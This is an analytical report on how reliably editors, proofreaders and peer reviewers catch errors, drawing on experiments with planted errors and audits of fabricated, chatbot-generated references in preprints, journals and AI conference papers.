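Later experiments in the series found a limit to what probes can do. In the eye-tracking experiment, probes cut misses from 32% to 24%, mainly because people looked sooner at things resembling the probes. When every probe showed the same target, detection of the other target didn't improve. A publisher that planted invented references in its editors' work might therefore make them better at spotting invented references but no better at spotting real ones cited for the wrong claim.

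Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require at airports, inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught one. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, who must take remedial training if their monthly score falls too low. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't weigh the gain against any extra bag searches. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

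Motivation is easier to change. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports five experiments with 20 untrained participants in each group. Each person searched 500 images, 4% of which contained a target. The table compares each treated group with an untreated one.

| What participants received | Images | Misses | False alarms |
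|---|---|---|---|
| A false report that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people miss 20% | Mammograms | Lower by 1.6 standard deviations | Higher by 1.3 |
| The same report, plus a false report of too many false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | Higher by 1.0 |
| A pledge to search as well as they could, which they signed | Letters | Lower by 0.8 | No clear change |
| The same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
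| A text on the harm that wrong diagnoses do | Mammograms | Lower by 0.9 | No clear change |

False praise had no effect. Explaining what was at stake seems to have worked, whereas Mackworth's exhortations to pay attention had failed, which makes this the most useful result for anyone who writes instructions. But the groups were small, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Screeners or editors who already know the stakes may also gain less from an explanation. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward.

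Evidence on second readers is mixed, and the sources disagree about what one of the studies found. Kunar and colleagues cite the 2007 experiments as showing that a second searcher reduced the effect, while Becker and colleagues, and Peltier and Becker, cite the same paper as showing that it did not. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong or incomplete, though all three passed peer review. A 2021 study by Kunar and others found fewer misses with two readers. But two readers can both expect to find nothing, so a second reader should help less than calculations for independent checkers suggest.

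The most effective remedy is to have people pick the item that looks most like the target in every display, whether or not a target is there. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) found that this greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, but the method flags something in every harmless bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

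The method might work better for references than for bags. An editor could pick the five least convincing entries in each reference list and look them up in a database. The lookup would replace human judgement in the second step, and a false alarm would take less than a minute to rule out.

### A reference list in which 1% are fabricated

Everyone in these experiments judged by eye. A database search, by contrast, returns the same result whether half of all references are fabricated or one in a hundred, so rarity should have little effect on whether a completed search exposes an invented work. It should mainly affect whether people search at all and how soon they stop. This is an inference from other tasks, since none of these studies involved references.

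An editor who checks references has good reason to lose patience, because fabrications are rare. If 1% of references are fabricated and each manuscript has 39 references, the editor will find one fabrication in every two or three manuscripts on average. At about 25 minutes of title searches per manuscript, each fabrication takes roughly an hour to find. At the 0.14% rate that İlter found in survey papers, the editor will find one in every 18 manuscripts, after more than seven hours of searching. Fabrications also cluster in a few papers, so the editor will usually check many lists in a row without finding any. Suppose the editor would recognise and remove 95% of the fabrications looked up. If the editor gets discouraged and looks up only 60% of references instead of all of them, the catch rate falls from 95% to 57%, although the detection rate hasn't changed.

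Rarity can also affect a search that the editor does carry out, because a real work may be missing from a database. Suppose the first database lacks 2% of real works and all invented ones. Among 10,000 references with 100 fabrications, 298 will have no match, and a third of those are fabricated. With 14 fabrications, about 214 will have no match, and only 7% of those are fabricated. An editor who has learned that a missing record usually means a gap in the database may adopt a stricter criterion for calling a reference fabricated, and pass it without checking the next three databases, which would have settled the matter.

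Misattributed citations should be more exposed to the effect, since checking a database can't establish whether a passage supports a claim. It is less clear which way the criterion would move. An editor who expects citations to be sound may accept doubtful ones, but one who works without feedback could start objecting to trivial mismatches, as people did in the sorting tasks.

An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers would give three groups of editors a series of reference lists to check, with fabrications making up 1% of the references for one group, 10% for another and 50% for the third. The last list would be the same for everyone, so that the groups differed only in what they had learned to expect. Software would record which references each editor looked up, how many databases they tried and how long they spent. If the inference is right, the 1% group will look up fewer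 references in the last list and abandon more searches early, but will recognise invented works as often as the other groups when they complete a search. If the 1% group also accepts more invented works after a full search, rarity affects judgement even when editors have seen the evidence, and telling them to look up every reference would not be enough.

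## Proofreaders and peer reviewers tested with planted errors

Unlike factory inspectors and baggage screeners, citation checkers read text. Researchers have measured how well people find errors in text by planting a known number of them. The simplest of these experiments use spelling errors.

### Misspellings and wrong words

Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, showed young adults one sentence at a time and asked whether it contained a spelling error, as a third of the sentences did. In the first experiment, every error was a nonword, such as "trcak" for "track", and participants caught 89% of them. In the second, every error was a real word that didn't fit, such as "trial" for "trail" in "on the trial behind the high school", and participants caught 81%. They also wrongly flagged slightly more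 of the correct sentences (3% to 4%, up from 2%), and d′, a measure of how well they could tell errors from correct text, fell from 3.05 to 2.53.

Those conditions were easy because participants knew which kind of error to expect and saw a message whenever they answered wrongly. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) used a task closer to ordinary proofreading. Forty-eight people looked for eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning in passages of about 350 words, with seven minutes for each passage. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. One error of meaning described snow as "never building up" on a mountain, when the rest of the sentence required the opposite.

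Half of the passages marked the errors in bold italics, and people failed to correct only 7% of them. In the unmarked passages they missed 39%. Nearly all of the missed corrections therefore came from failing to notice errors rather than being unable to fix them. Marking helped most with errors of meaning, where accuracy rose from 39% to about 76%.

In other studies, detection rates vary widely even for spelling errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts average detection at 81% for simple misspellings and 66% for more complex ones. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, which used mistakes typical of Danish school essays, readers noticed 21% to 43% of misspellings, depending on which of four common kinds they were. Most of these sounded much like the correct word, and some readers may not have known the right spelling. Similarly, an editor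 who doesn't know a field's literature may not know when a reference is wrong.

### Why errors that look right get through

Schotter and colleagues explain the gap between "trcak" and "trial" by the work each requires. A reader can reject "trcak" just by noticing that it isn't a word. To reject "trial", the reader has to recognise the word, understand the sentence and see that the two don't match. Shafto cites earlier experiments in which noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but did not affect their search for misspellings. This suggests that spotting a misspelling is close to automatic, while checking a word against its context takes attention.

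In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, people were also more likely to miss a misspelling when the context made the word easy to predict. About 91% spotted "systim" after "cosmos", and 87% spotted it after "solar". The difference is small in that example, but it means that readers check text less closely when it reads the way they expect.

A fabricated reference usually looks right. The surnames belong to people who work in the field, the journal exists, and the volume and page numbers have the usual form. In one respect it is harder to spot than "trial", because the rest of the sentence shows that "trial" is wrong, whereas nothing on the page shows that the cited article doesn't exist. Only a few fabrications are visibly malformed, like the unfilled templates in Ansari's sample.

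Searching a database for the title makes a fabricated citation easier to catch, because an invented title won't be there, just as "trcak" isn't in a dictionary. A misattributed work will be there, as "trial" is in a dictionary, so the checker must still decide whether it fits the sentence. Shafto's 39% detection rate for errors of meaning is the closest proofreading result to a citation that reverses its source's finding. Citation checkers may catch more, because they can open the source and compare, while Shafto's readers had only the passage.

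Readers also adjust their checking to the errors they expect. People normally spend longer on words that are unexpected in context. Schotter and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that this slowing increased when participants were looking for wrong words, but not when they were looking for non-words. If the same is true of references, an editor warned about "hallucinated citations" may confirm that each work exists but pay no extra attention to whether it supports the text.

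### Checking one's own work

*Proofreading familiar text* reports experiments in which people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. Writers often say that they can't see their own mistakes, but these results suggest that familiarity isn't the reason. An author, unlike someone who has only read the passage, remembers what the text was supposed to say and may read that instead of what is there.

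Spreadsheets provide some indirect evidence. Panko lists inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using or had submitted to the tax authorities. Commercial auditors did most of the inspections and spent several days on each spreadsheet. Inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. The people who built them had presumably checked them and missed these errors, though nobody knows how many others they had already corrected.

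An author who takes a reference from a chatbot without having read the paper has no memory to check it against, however well they know their own draft. They may therefore miss errors that someone who has read the paper might notice, such as wrong co-authors or an unfamiliar finding.

### Spreadsheets, computer code and teams

Panko, who works at the University of Hawaii's business school, has collected results on error checking for decades. A single programmer reading through code finds only 20% to 40% of the faults. In nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people found an average of 60% of the errors. Panko contrasts these detection rates with the 95% to 99% accuracy that people achieve when they write, calculate or enter data.

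Detection rates vary widely between spreadsheet errors. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found three of the errors, fewer than 40% found half of them, and more than 40% missed even the simplest ones. Panko adds that people are especially bad at noticing omissions, such as a cost left out of a formula. Checking for misattribution is similar, because a checker often has to establish that a claim is missing from the source. If they don't find the claim, they have to decide when they have read enough.

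Software companies respond to the low individual rates by having teams of three to five or more inspect the same code. Panko (1999) tested this idea in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, using 60 students and a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. When they then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, the groups found 83%.

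If the three members had made independent errors, at least one of them would have found a given error 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.95

The actual result was 12 points lower, so the members tended to miss the same errors, as the inspectors at IBM did. In the meetings, no group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group dropped an error that a member had already found. A publisher with two people available to check a reference list could have them work separately and merge their notes without meeting.

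The students were also overconfident when they worked alone. Panko argues that people in general become overconfident because they remember the errors they catch and never learn how many they missed. An editor who has removed two invented references from a manuscript may therefore feel sure that the rest are sound, even though finding two is a reason to suspect more.

### Nine major errors in each paper

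Peer reviewers are experts who advise a journal on whether to publish a paper. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the largest test of their checking, which took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers chose three published reports of randomised trials, all comparing ways of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. Reviewers received the papers one at a time over several months and had three weeks to review each one. They knew the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them.

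In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. In all three papers, they most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned participants to groups. They did particularly badly on errors about the study's context.

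The number of errors reviewers found varied a good deal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error. Some reviewers were evidently more thorough or more skilled than others, so a journal that sends a paper to two reviewers may get two good checks or two poor ones.

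Two smaller experiments from 1998 produced similar averages. In one, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they got back mentioned an average of two weaknesses. Some reviewers didn't know who had written the paper, some had to sign their reports, and one group didn't know it was in an experiment. None of these differences significantly affected the number of weaknesses mentioned. The last comparison suggests that the later trial's results weren't distorted much by its reviewers all knowing they were in a study.

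For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and 203 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal assessed it. The reviewers identified about a third of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the report's conclusions. Accepting a misattributed citation is a similar mistake, because the claim goes beyond its evidence. The reviewers had an advantage over a citation checker, though, because the claim and the evidence were in the same document.

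### What training adds

The *BMJ* trial mainly tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group got neither. More than 80% of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve.

| Paper | Control group | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
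| Third, about six months after training | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

The table gives the average number of major errors found, out of nine. On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more error than untrained reviewers. The gap was smaller on the third, and Schroter and colleagues concluded that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared. That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reports a result for one trial that matches the numbers for the third *BMJ* paper. With the two trained groups combined, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Some benefit probably lasted, but it was about half an error, and trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors.

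Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Because the later averages come from a somewhat better group, the increase from 2.58 to 3.0 over the three papers doesn't show that practice helps.

Reminders may do even less than training. Cochrane also reviewed two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which reviewers received e-mails reminding them to check items on a reporting checklist. The manuscripts then contained about two percentage points more of the required information, a difference that could be due to chance. These trials are indirect evidence about checking because they measured the manuscripts rather than what reviewers noticed. They are still relevant because an e-mail reminding reviewers to verify the references would be a very similar intervention.

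Experience makes little difference either. Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected a spreadsheet faster but found no more errors. Checking references may be easier to teach than reviewing a trial, since someone can learn to search four databases within a day. But a trained reviewer still has to choose to run those searches for each reference.

### A published trial with 39 contradictions

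Planted errors may be more or less obvious than real ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided this problem by using a published paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that already contained many errors. They counted only discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true. For example, the paper reported that 18.1% of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. A table also gave the change in a measurement as −29.3, although it fell only from 1,546 to 1,539.

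The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students and the rest mostly doctors and scientists, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. Those who recorded their time typically spent 20 minutes. There were 39 discrepancies, two of which the researchers learned about from participants. On average, participants found 4.7% of them, and 62% found none. The best reader found 26. Even the most commonly noticed discrepancy was one that 82% of participants missed, and nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure grade of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative values.

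Many readers had not done what the researchers asked. When questioned afterwards, only 78 of the 260 described looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Others had compared the treatment groups or thought about the conclusions, as doctors normally do when they read a paper. But incomplete checking can't explain the whole result. Even if those 78 had made all 474 finds, they would have caught only 16% of the discrepancies.

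A more likely reason is that readers can't see most of these errors without doing a calculation. The figure of 18.1% looks like any other percentage, and a reader has to divide by 200 to see that it's impossible. Few people will do that for every number in a table. Fabricated references also look normal until someone checks them, but a reader can look up a title without suspecting a particular kind of error.

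Participants who spent longer reading or had more publications found slightly more discrepancies (correlations of 0.22 and 0.13). Those who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. The 4.7% is much lower than the rates from the peer-review experiments, but these readers were less experienced, had volunteered on the spot and had far more errors to find, so it is better evidence about casual readers than about reviewers.

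### The reviewer who stopped at three flaws

Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, raised this point in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* test paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one used in the experiment by Godlee and colleagues. She told the editors that the paper was probably beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She suspects that many reviewers did much the same, and she objects to treating peer review as a hunt for errors instead of a scholarly judgement.

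Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some reviewers may have stopped reporting errors once they had found enough to reject a paper. Such reviewers have a higher detection rate than their reviews show, and this report classes the errors they noticed but left out as failures of action. Reviewers may also have spent their time on real weaknesses that had not been planted, which did not count toward their scores.

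But stopping early can't account for most of the shortfall. The mean score was two of the eight planted errors, so a reviewer who found only three did better than average. If reviewers usually stopped only after finding enough to justify rejection, those who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than the others, who had no reason to stop. In the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors. Over 60% of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%.

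Noticing more errors is itself a reason to reject a paper, which weakens this comparison. The rejecting reviewers also may not have listed every error they saw, so their true detection rate may well be higher than 39%. Such underreporting is a much less likely explanation for the low rate among reviewers who accepted the paper. They had found no fatal flaw that would lead them to stop early, and they still missed more than four-fifths of the major errors.

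Greenhalgh's broader point holds for decisions about a whole paper. Most reviewers in the *BMJ* trial correctly recommended rejection, although they had reported less than a third of the major errors. One or two serious flaws are enough for a reviewer to reject a paper, but an editor correcting a reference list has to find every bad entry.

The difference matters for fabricated references because they cluster. Suppose a paper has five of them, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each one independently. The reviewer will catch at least one 83% of the time:

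1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ ≈ 0.83

If that first catch leads the reviewer or editor to look up every reference, the catch rate for the paper could be far above 30%. If the reviewer reports only that reference and the author corrects it, the other four will probably stay in the paper. When a paper has only one fabricated reference, the chance of catching it is still 30%, regardless of what the reviewer would do after finding it.

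### Nobody planted a false reference

None of these experiments appears to have planted a fabricated or misattributed citation. All 14 errors in each *BMJ* test paper were methodological. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with trainee doctors, used manuscripts with ten errors each, all in statistics and research methods. The figure of about 30% therefore measures how well reviewers criticise a study's design, not the share of false references they catch.

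The true share of invented references that reviewers catch could be higher or lower. A trained reviewer can spot biased randomisation by reading the paper but has to look up a reference to discover that it is invented, so the average catch rate would mostly depend on how many reviewers look up the titles.

Some reviewers in the *BMJ* trial told Schroter and colleagues that they had searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. Someone checking a corrupted reference whose identifier opens a genuine article can likewise either trust the reference or look harder for errors.

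## Fabricated references in preprints, journals and conference papers

Authors now submit manuscripts with fabricated references, so researchers can study how often people catch them without planting any, but nobody knows how many there were at the start. To deal with this, Zhao and colleagues compared papers on either side of a check in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They used preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the servers arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and bioRxiv, which covers biology.

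An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained in the version a journal published. These figures imply removal rates of about 21% and 15%. These rates are the closest we have to a measured catch rate for fabricated references, but both need substantial adjustment.

### Counting the excess

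Zhao and colleagues started with 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a server for social science and law) and PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal articles). Their software searched for each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired titles the software had garbled, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of the remaining references, but not all of them.

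Many references in that pool are real works that the databases lack. The researchers therefore compared the unmatched share with its level before ChatGPT, when language models could hardly have contributed to it, rather than judging each reference. For example, if 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, the researchers would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models. In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Projecting to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025.

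The comparison cancels out the effect of obscure journals and misread files, provided they are as common as they used to be. But it counts as fabrication anything else that has raised the unmatched share since 2022, such as more citations of blog posts and software documentation that the cleaning step fails to remove.

The method misses hybrids, such as a real title with invented authors. It also passes a nonexistent work if several other papers cite its title. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. A person who searches for a title and stops at the first result can make the same mistake, so a proper check requires finding the work itself, not just an entry for it.

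### Manuscripts that arXiv turned away

arXiv's moderators, with help from automated screening, decide whether a submission belongs on the server. They don't systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and estimated that by August 2025 2.2% of the references in them were non-existent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts.

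Most of the 21% that moderation stopped is probably a by-product of rejecting weak papers. If rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the usual rate and held 21% of all non-existent citations, they must have held about 5.6% of all the references submitted:

(4.5 × 0.056) ÷ (4.5 × 0.056 + 0.944) ≈ 0.21

Rejecting the same volume of text at random would therefore have stopped about 6% of the non-existent citations. The other 15 percentage points arise because fabricated references tend to appear in manuscripts that have other faults. This assumes that the ratio of 4.5 held for the whole period, which is a simplification. Some moderators may have rejected a paper because they noticed an invented reference, but the estimate can't separate those cases from the rest.

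Rejecting a paper also doesn't correct it. The authors can still post it on another server or send it to a journal with the reference in it. The catch rate of arXiv's moderators could therefore be close to zero.

### References that disappeared before publication

Journals are a better test because editors, reviewers and copy editors all handle the manuscript. Zhao and colleagues used PubMed Central to find the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. In the published versions, 14.7% of the non-existent citations no longer appeared.

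Reviewers can't be credited with all of these removals. An author may have discovered the mistake while revising, or a copy editor may have asked for a missing page number that nobody could supply. Authors also cut references for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as length limits. If 5% of sound references disappear between preprint and publication, and fabricated ones are cut for the same ordinary reasons at the same rate, then only about 10% of the remaining fabricated references disappeared for other reasons (1 − 0.853 ÷ 0.95). The 5% is a guess, and the study would be more informative with a measured figure for sound references in the same preprints.

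Real works among the unmatched references would bias the result in the opposite direction. Nobody has a reason to remove a reference to a real article in an obscure journal, so nearly all such references would survive and make journals look worse at catching fabrications than they are. An excess over a baseline can't identify which references in a particular preprint are fabricated, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they dealt with this when they traced individual papers. The table shows how large the bias could be if 95% of real references survive.

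| Share of the traced references that are real works | Implied removal rate for fabricated references |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Half | 24% |
| Four-fifths | 54% |

Audits that end with a manual check suggest that a very high share of suspicious references can be real works. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. İlter confirmed 13 of 326. Both audits searched less widely before the manual check than Zhao and colleagues did, so their lists probably contained more real works. If no more than half of the references traced from bioRxiv were real, journals and authors together removed between 10% and 25% of the fabricated ones.

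The sample also leaves out papers that journals rejected, including any in which a reviewer spotted an invented reference. Journals could therefore stop a larger share of fabrications than the sample shows, though some of the rejected papers will have come out in another journal with the reference intact.

More prestigious journals don't seem to do much better, except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, the rate of non-existent citations was markedly higher in the tenth of journals with the least scientific impact and markedly lower in the top tenth. In between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. Journals receive different manuscripts, so this is weak evidence of how well they check citations. But if checking improved steadily with prestige, the rate would probably fall steadily too.

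Co-authors are another possible safeguard, since they can read the reference list before submission. Papers with one author or a small team had higher rates of non-existent citations than papers with large teams. The extra readers may be catching some, or large teams may take fewer references from chatbots.

### Audits of accepted papers

Most other studies count fabricated references in papers that have already passed peer review. The largest is the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, in which Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first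 seven weeks of 2026.

Computer science conferences have higher rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe) audited 17,842 papers from three computational-linguistics conference series and found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used its RefChecker software to check accepted papers from three AI conferences and one computer security conference. It counted references to works that don't exist and references with largely wrong author lists, but ignored wrong years and venues.

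GPTZero scanned papers from one of the same conferences, NeurIPS, and found the 100 cases that Ansari sorted into types. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues write in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that at least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. GPTZero sells the software it used, so it benefits from alarming results, but it published each reference and anyone can look them up.

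| Audit | Papers | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Computational linguistics, 2024 | 0.3% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Computational linguistics, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 5% with at least two |

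Russinovich and colleagues' figure for NeurIPS 2025 is more than four times that of Shmatko and colleagues, even though it counts only papers with two or more fabrications. Shmatko and colleagues listed 100 confirmed cases but said they had found hundreds, so their 1.1% is a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues describe theirs as "likely" hallucinations, and some may be real works that the software failed to find. The true share of affected papers is probably between the two figures.

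The gap is wider in biomedicine. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 non-existent citations in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which wholly invented works often lack. Practical Neurology adds that they tested how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed. Their count must therefore be too low. The size of the difference also suggests that some of the citations Zhao and colleagues counted as non-existent refer to real works, which is a further reason to think that journals remove somewhat more than 15% of fabricated references.

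The audits agree more on how fabrications are spread across papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references had no match. In two-thirds of the affected papers in *HalluCitation Matters*, the software flagged only one or two references. İlter's small sample was an exception, with two papers containing most of the fabrications. Sakai and colleagues argue that reviewers find it very hard to notice a few bad entries among dozens of good ones, especially outside their specialty. When a paper has only one or two, a reviewer is also unlikely to come across one by chance and start to suspect the rest.

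### What a count of survivors leaves out

None of these audits gives a catch rate, because the number of fabrications in print depends on two unknowns:

published fabrications = submitted fabrications × (1 − share removed)

The share of published papers that contain a fabricated reference does not show how well reviewers catch them. That share would be 1% if 1.25% of submissions had one and reviewers caught a fifth of these, or if 10% had one and reviewers caught nine-tenths.

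Trends have the same problem. The ninefold rise in Sakai and colleagues' figures would also have occurred if authors had submitted nine times as many fabricated references and reviewers had caught the same share as before. Sakai and colleagues take the rise as a sign that reviewers are struggling to detect these references, which may be right.

Published proceedings could have a low rate of fabricated references even if reviewers checked none of them, because rejecting a paper also removes its fabrications. NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of the papers submitted to its main track in 2025. If its reviewers had never looked at a reference, rejections would still have removed about three-quarters of the fabrications, and probably more, since weak papers tend to have more of them.

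*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports a scan of 300 papers under review at ICLR, a large AI conference. The scan found at least one fabricated reference in 50 of the papers, or one in six. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each paper, and most of them had missed the fabrication. Two of the 50 papers had an average score of 8 out of 10, which would almost certainly have led to acceptance.

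ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If one in six had a fabricated reference, about 3,250 papers were affected. The conference used software and several rounds of human checks to look for fabricated references, then rejected 779 papers without a full decision for all kinds of rule violations. Those rejections could include at most 24% of the estimated affected papers. This calculation is very rough because Esau and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 300 papers, and some authors may have been among the 5,042 who withdrew their work.

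The same data could provide a detection rate for peer reviewers. ICLR publishes its reviews, and Esau and colleagues listed a fabricated reference for each of the 50 papers, so someone could read the 150 to 250 reviews and count how many mention that reference. Nobody seems to have published such a count, though it would take only a few days. It would miss reviewers who noticed the fabrication but didn't mention it.

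### The final check at ACL 2026

According to the programme chairs of ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, reviewers in 2026 identified "many" non-existent references, and the conference rejected the submissions that contained them. The chairs then ran software on the final versions of the accepted papers. Senior organisers checked every reference it flagged and confirmed that more than 100 papers cited non-existent works. ACL rejected those papers too.

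Reviewers therefore catch some fabricated references, but they also let through more than 100 affected papers at a conference in a field that studies language models. Calculating a catch rate would require a number in place of "many" and an estimate of how many of the papers reviewers caught would otherwise have been accepted, because the later check covered only accepted papers.

Suppose the conference would have accepted a quarter of the submissions that reviewers caught. If reviewers caught 100, they would have stopped 25 of 125 affected papers on their way to publication, or 20%. If they caught 400, they would have stopped 100 of 200, or 50%. Both rates would be lower if the final check missed some papers. ACL's organisers presumably know how many submissions they rejected during review, so they could narrow this range by publishing that number.

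### Why reviewers miss them

Most reviewers don't check references thoroughly. The survey in *GhostCite* drew 94 valid responses, 30 of them from people who had recently reviewed for leading conferences. Of those 30, seven said they checked the reference section carefully, 18 said they skimmed it and five said they didn't check it.

Even reviewers who check references are usually looking for missing related work. When the survey asked what they looked for, 28 chose this, and only about ten chose whether the cited papers exist. Two reviewers said they frequently clicked on a DOI link to confirm that a paper exists, 13 did so occasionally, and 15 rarely or never did.

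These answers allow a crude estimate of coverage. If the two respondents who click frequently look up every reference and nobody else looks up any, the chance that at least one of three reviewers looks up the references is 1 − (28/30)³, or 19%. With five reviewers it is 29%. These rates are similar to the removal rates implied by Zhao's figures, but two people are too few for the match to mean much. Allowing for sampling error, the estimate for three reviewers could be anywhere from 5% to about 50%. People also tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys.

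Some published examples support the idea that reviewers miss fabrications because they don't look at the references, since the errors in them look suspicious even without a database search. One accepted NeurIPS paper cited a real article on web-browsing agents but gave its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and its preprint number as 2401.00001. Shmatko and colleagues list at least 13 fabricated references in another accepted paper, three of which have preprint numbers ending in "XXXX".

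If each of three reviewers had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of the 13 fabricated references, the chance that they would all miss every one would be less than 2%. GPTZero picked this paper out of thousands, so it could be one of those rare cases. It seems more likely that the reviewers never read the reference list closely, in which case the number of fabrications did not affect their chance of noticing one.

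Reviewers' expectations probably matter too. In the *GhostCite* survey, 24 of the 30 reviewers had never suspected a submission of containing a fake reference. Such reviewers have little reason to check references, and without checking, they are unlikely to find a fabrication that would change their minds.

Failure to act seems to be a smaller problem during review. *GhostCite* also asked what people would do if they found more than five incorrect or fake citations in a paper they were reviewing. Of the 94 respondents, 59.6% would reject the paper immediately and 40.4% would ask for an explanation. The survey didn't ask about a single fake reference. For a single minor error, such as a wrong year, 64.9% would just mention it in their minor comments. A reviewer who mistakes an invented reference for such an error may do the same, and the author may then "correct" a reference to a work that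 doesn't exist.

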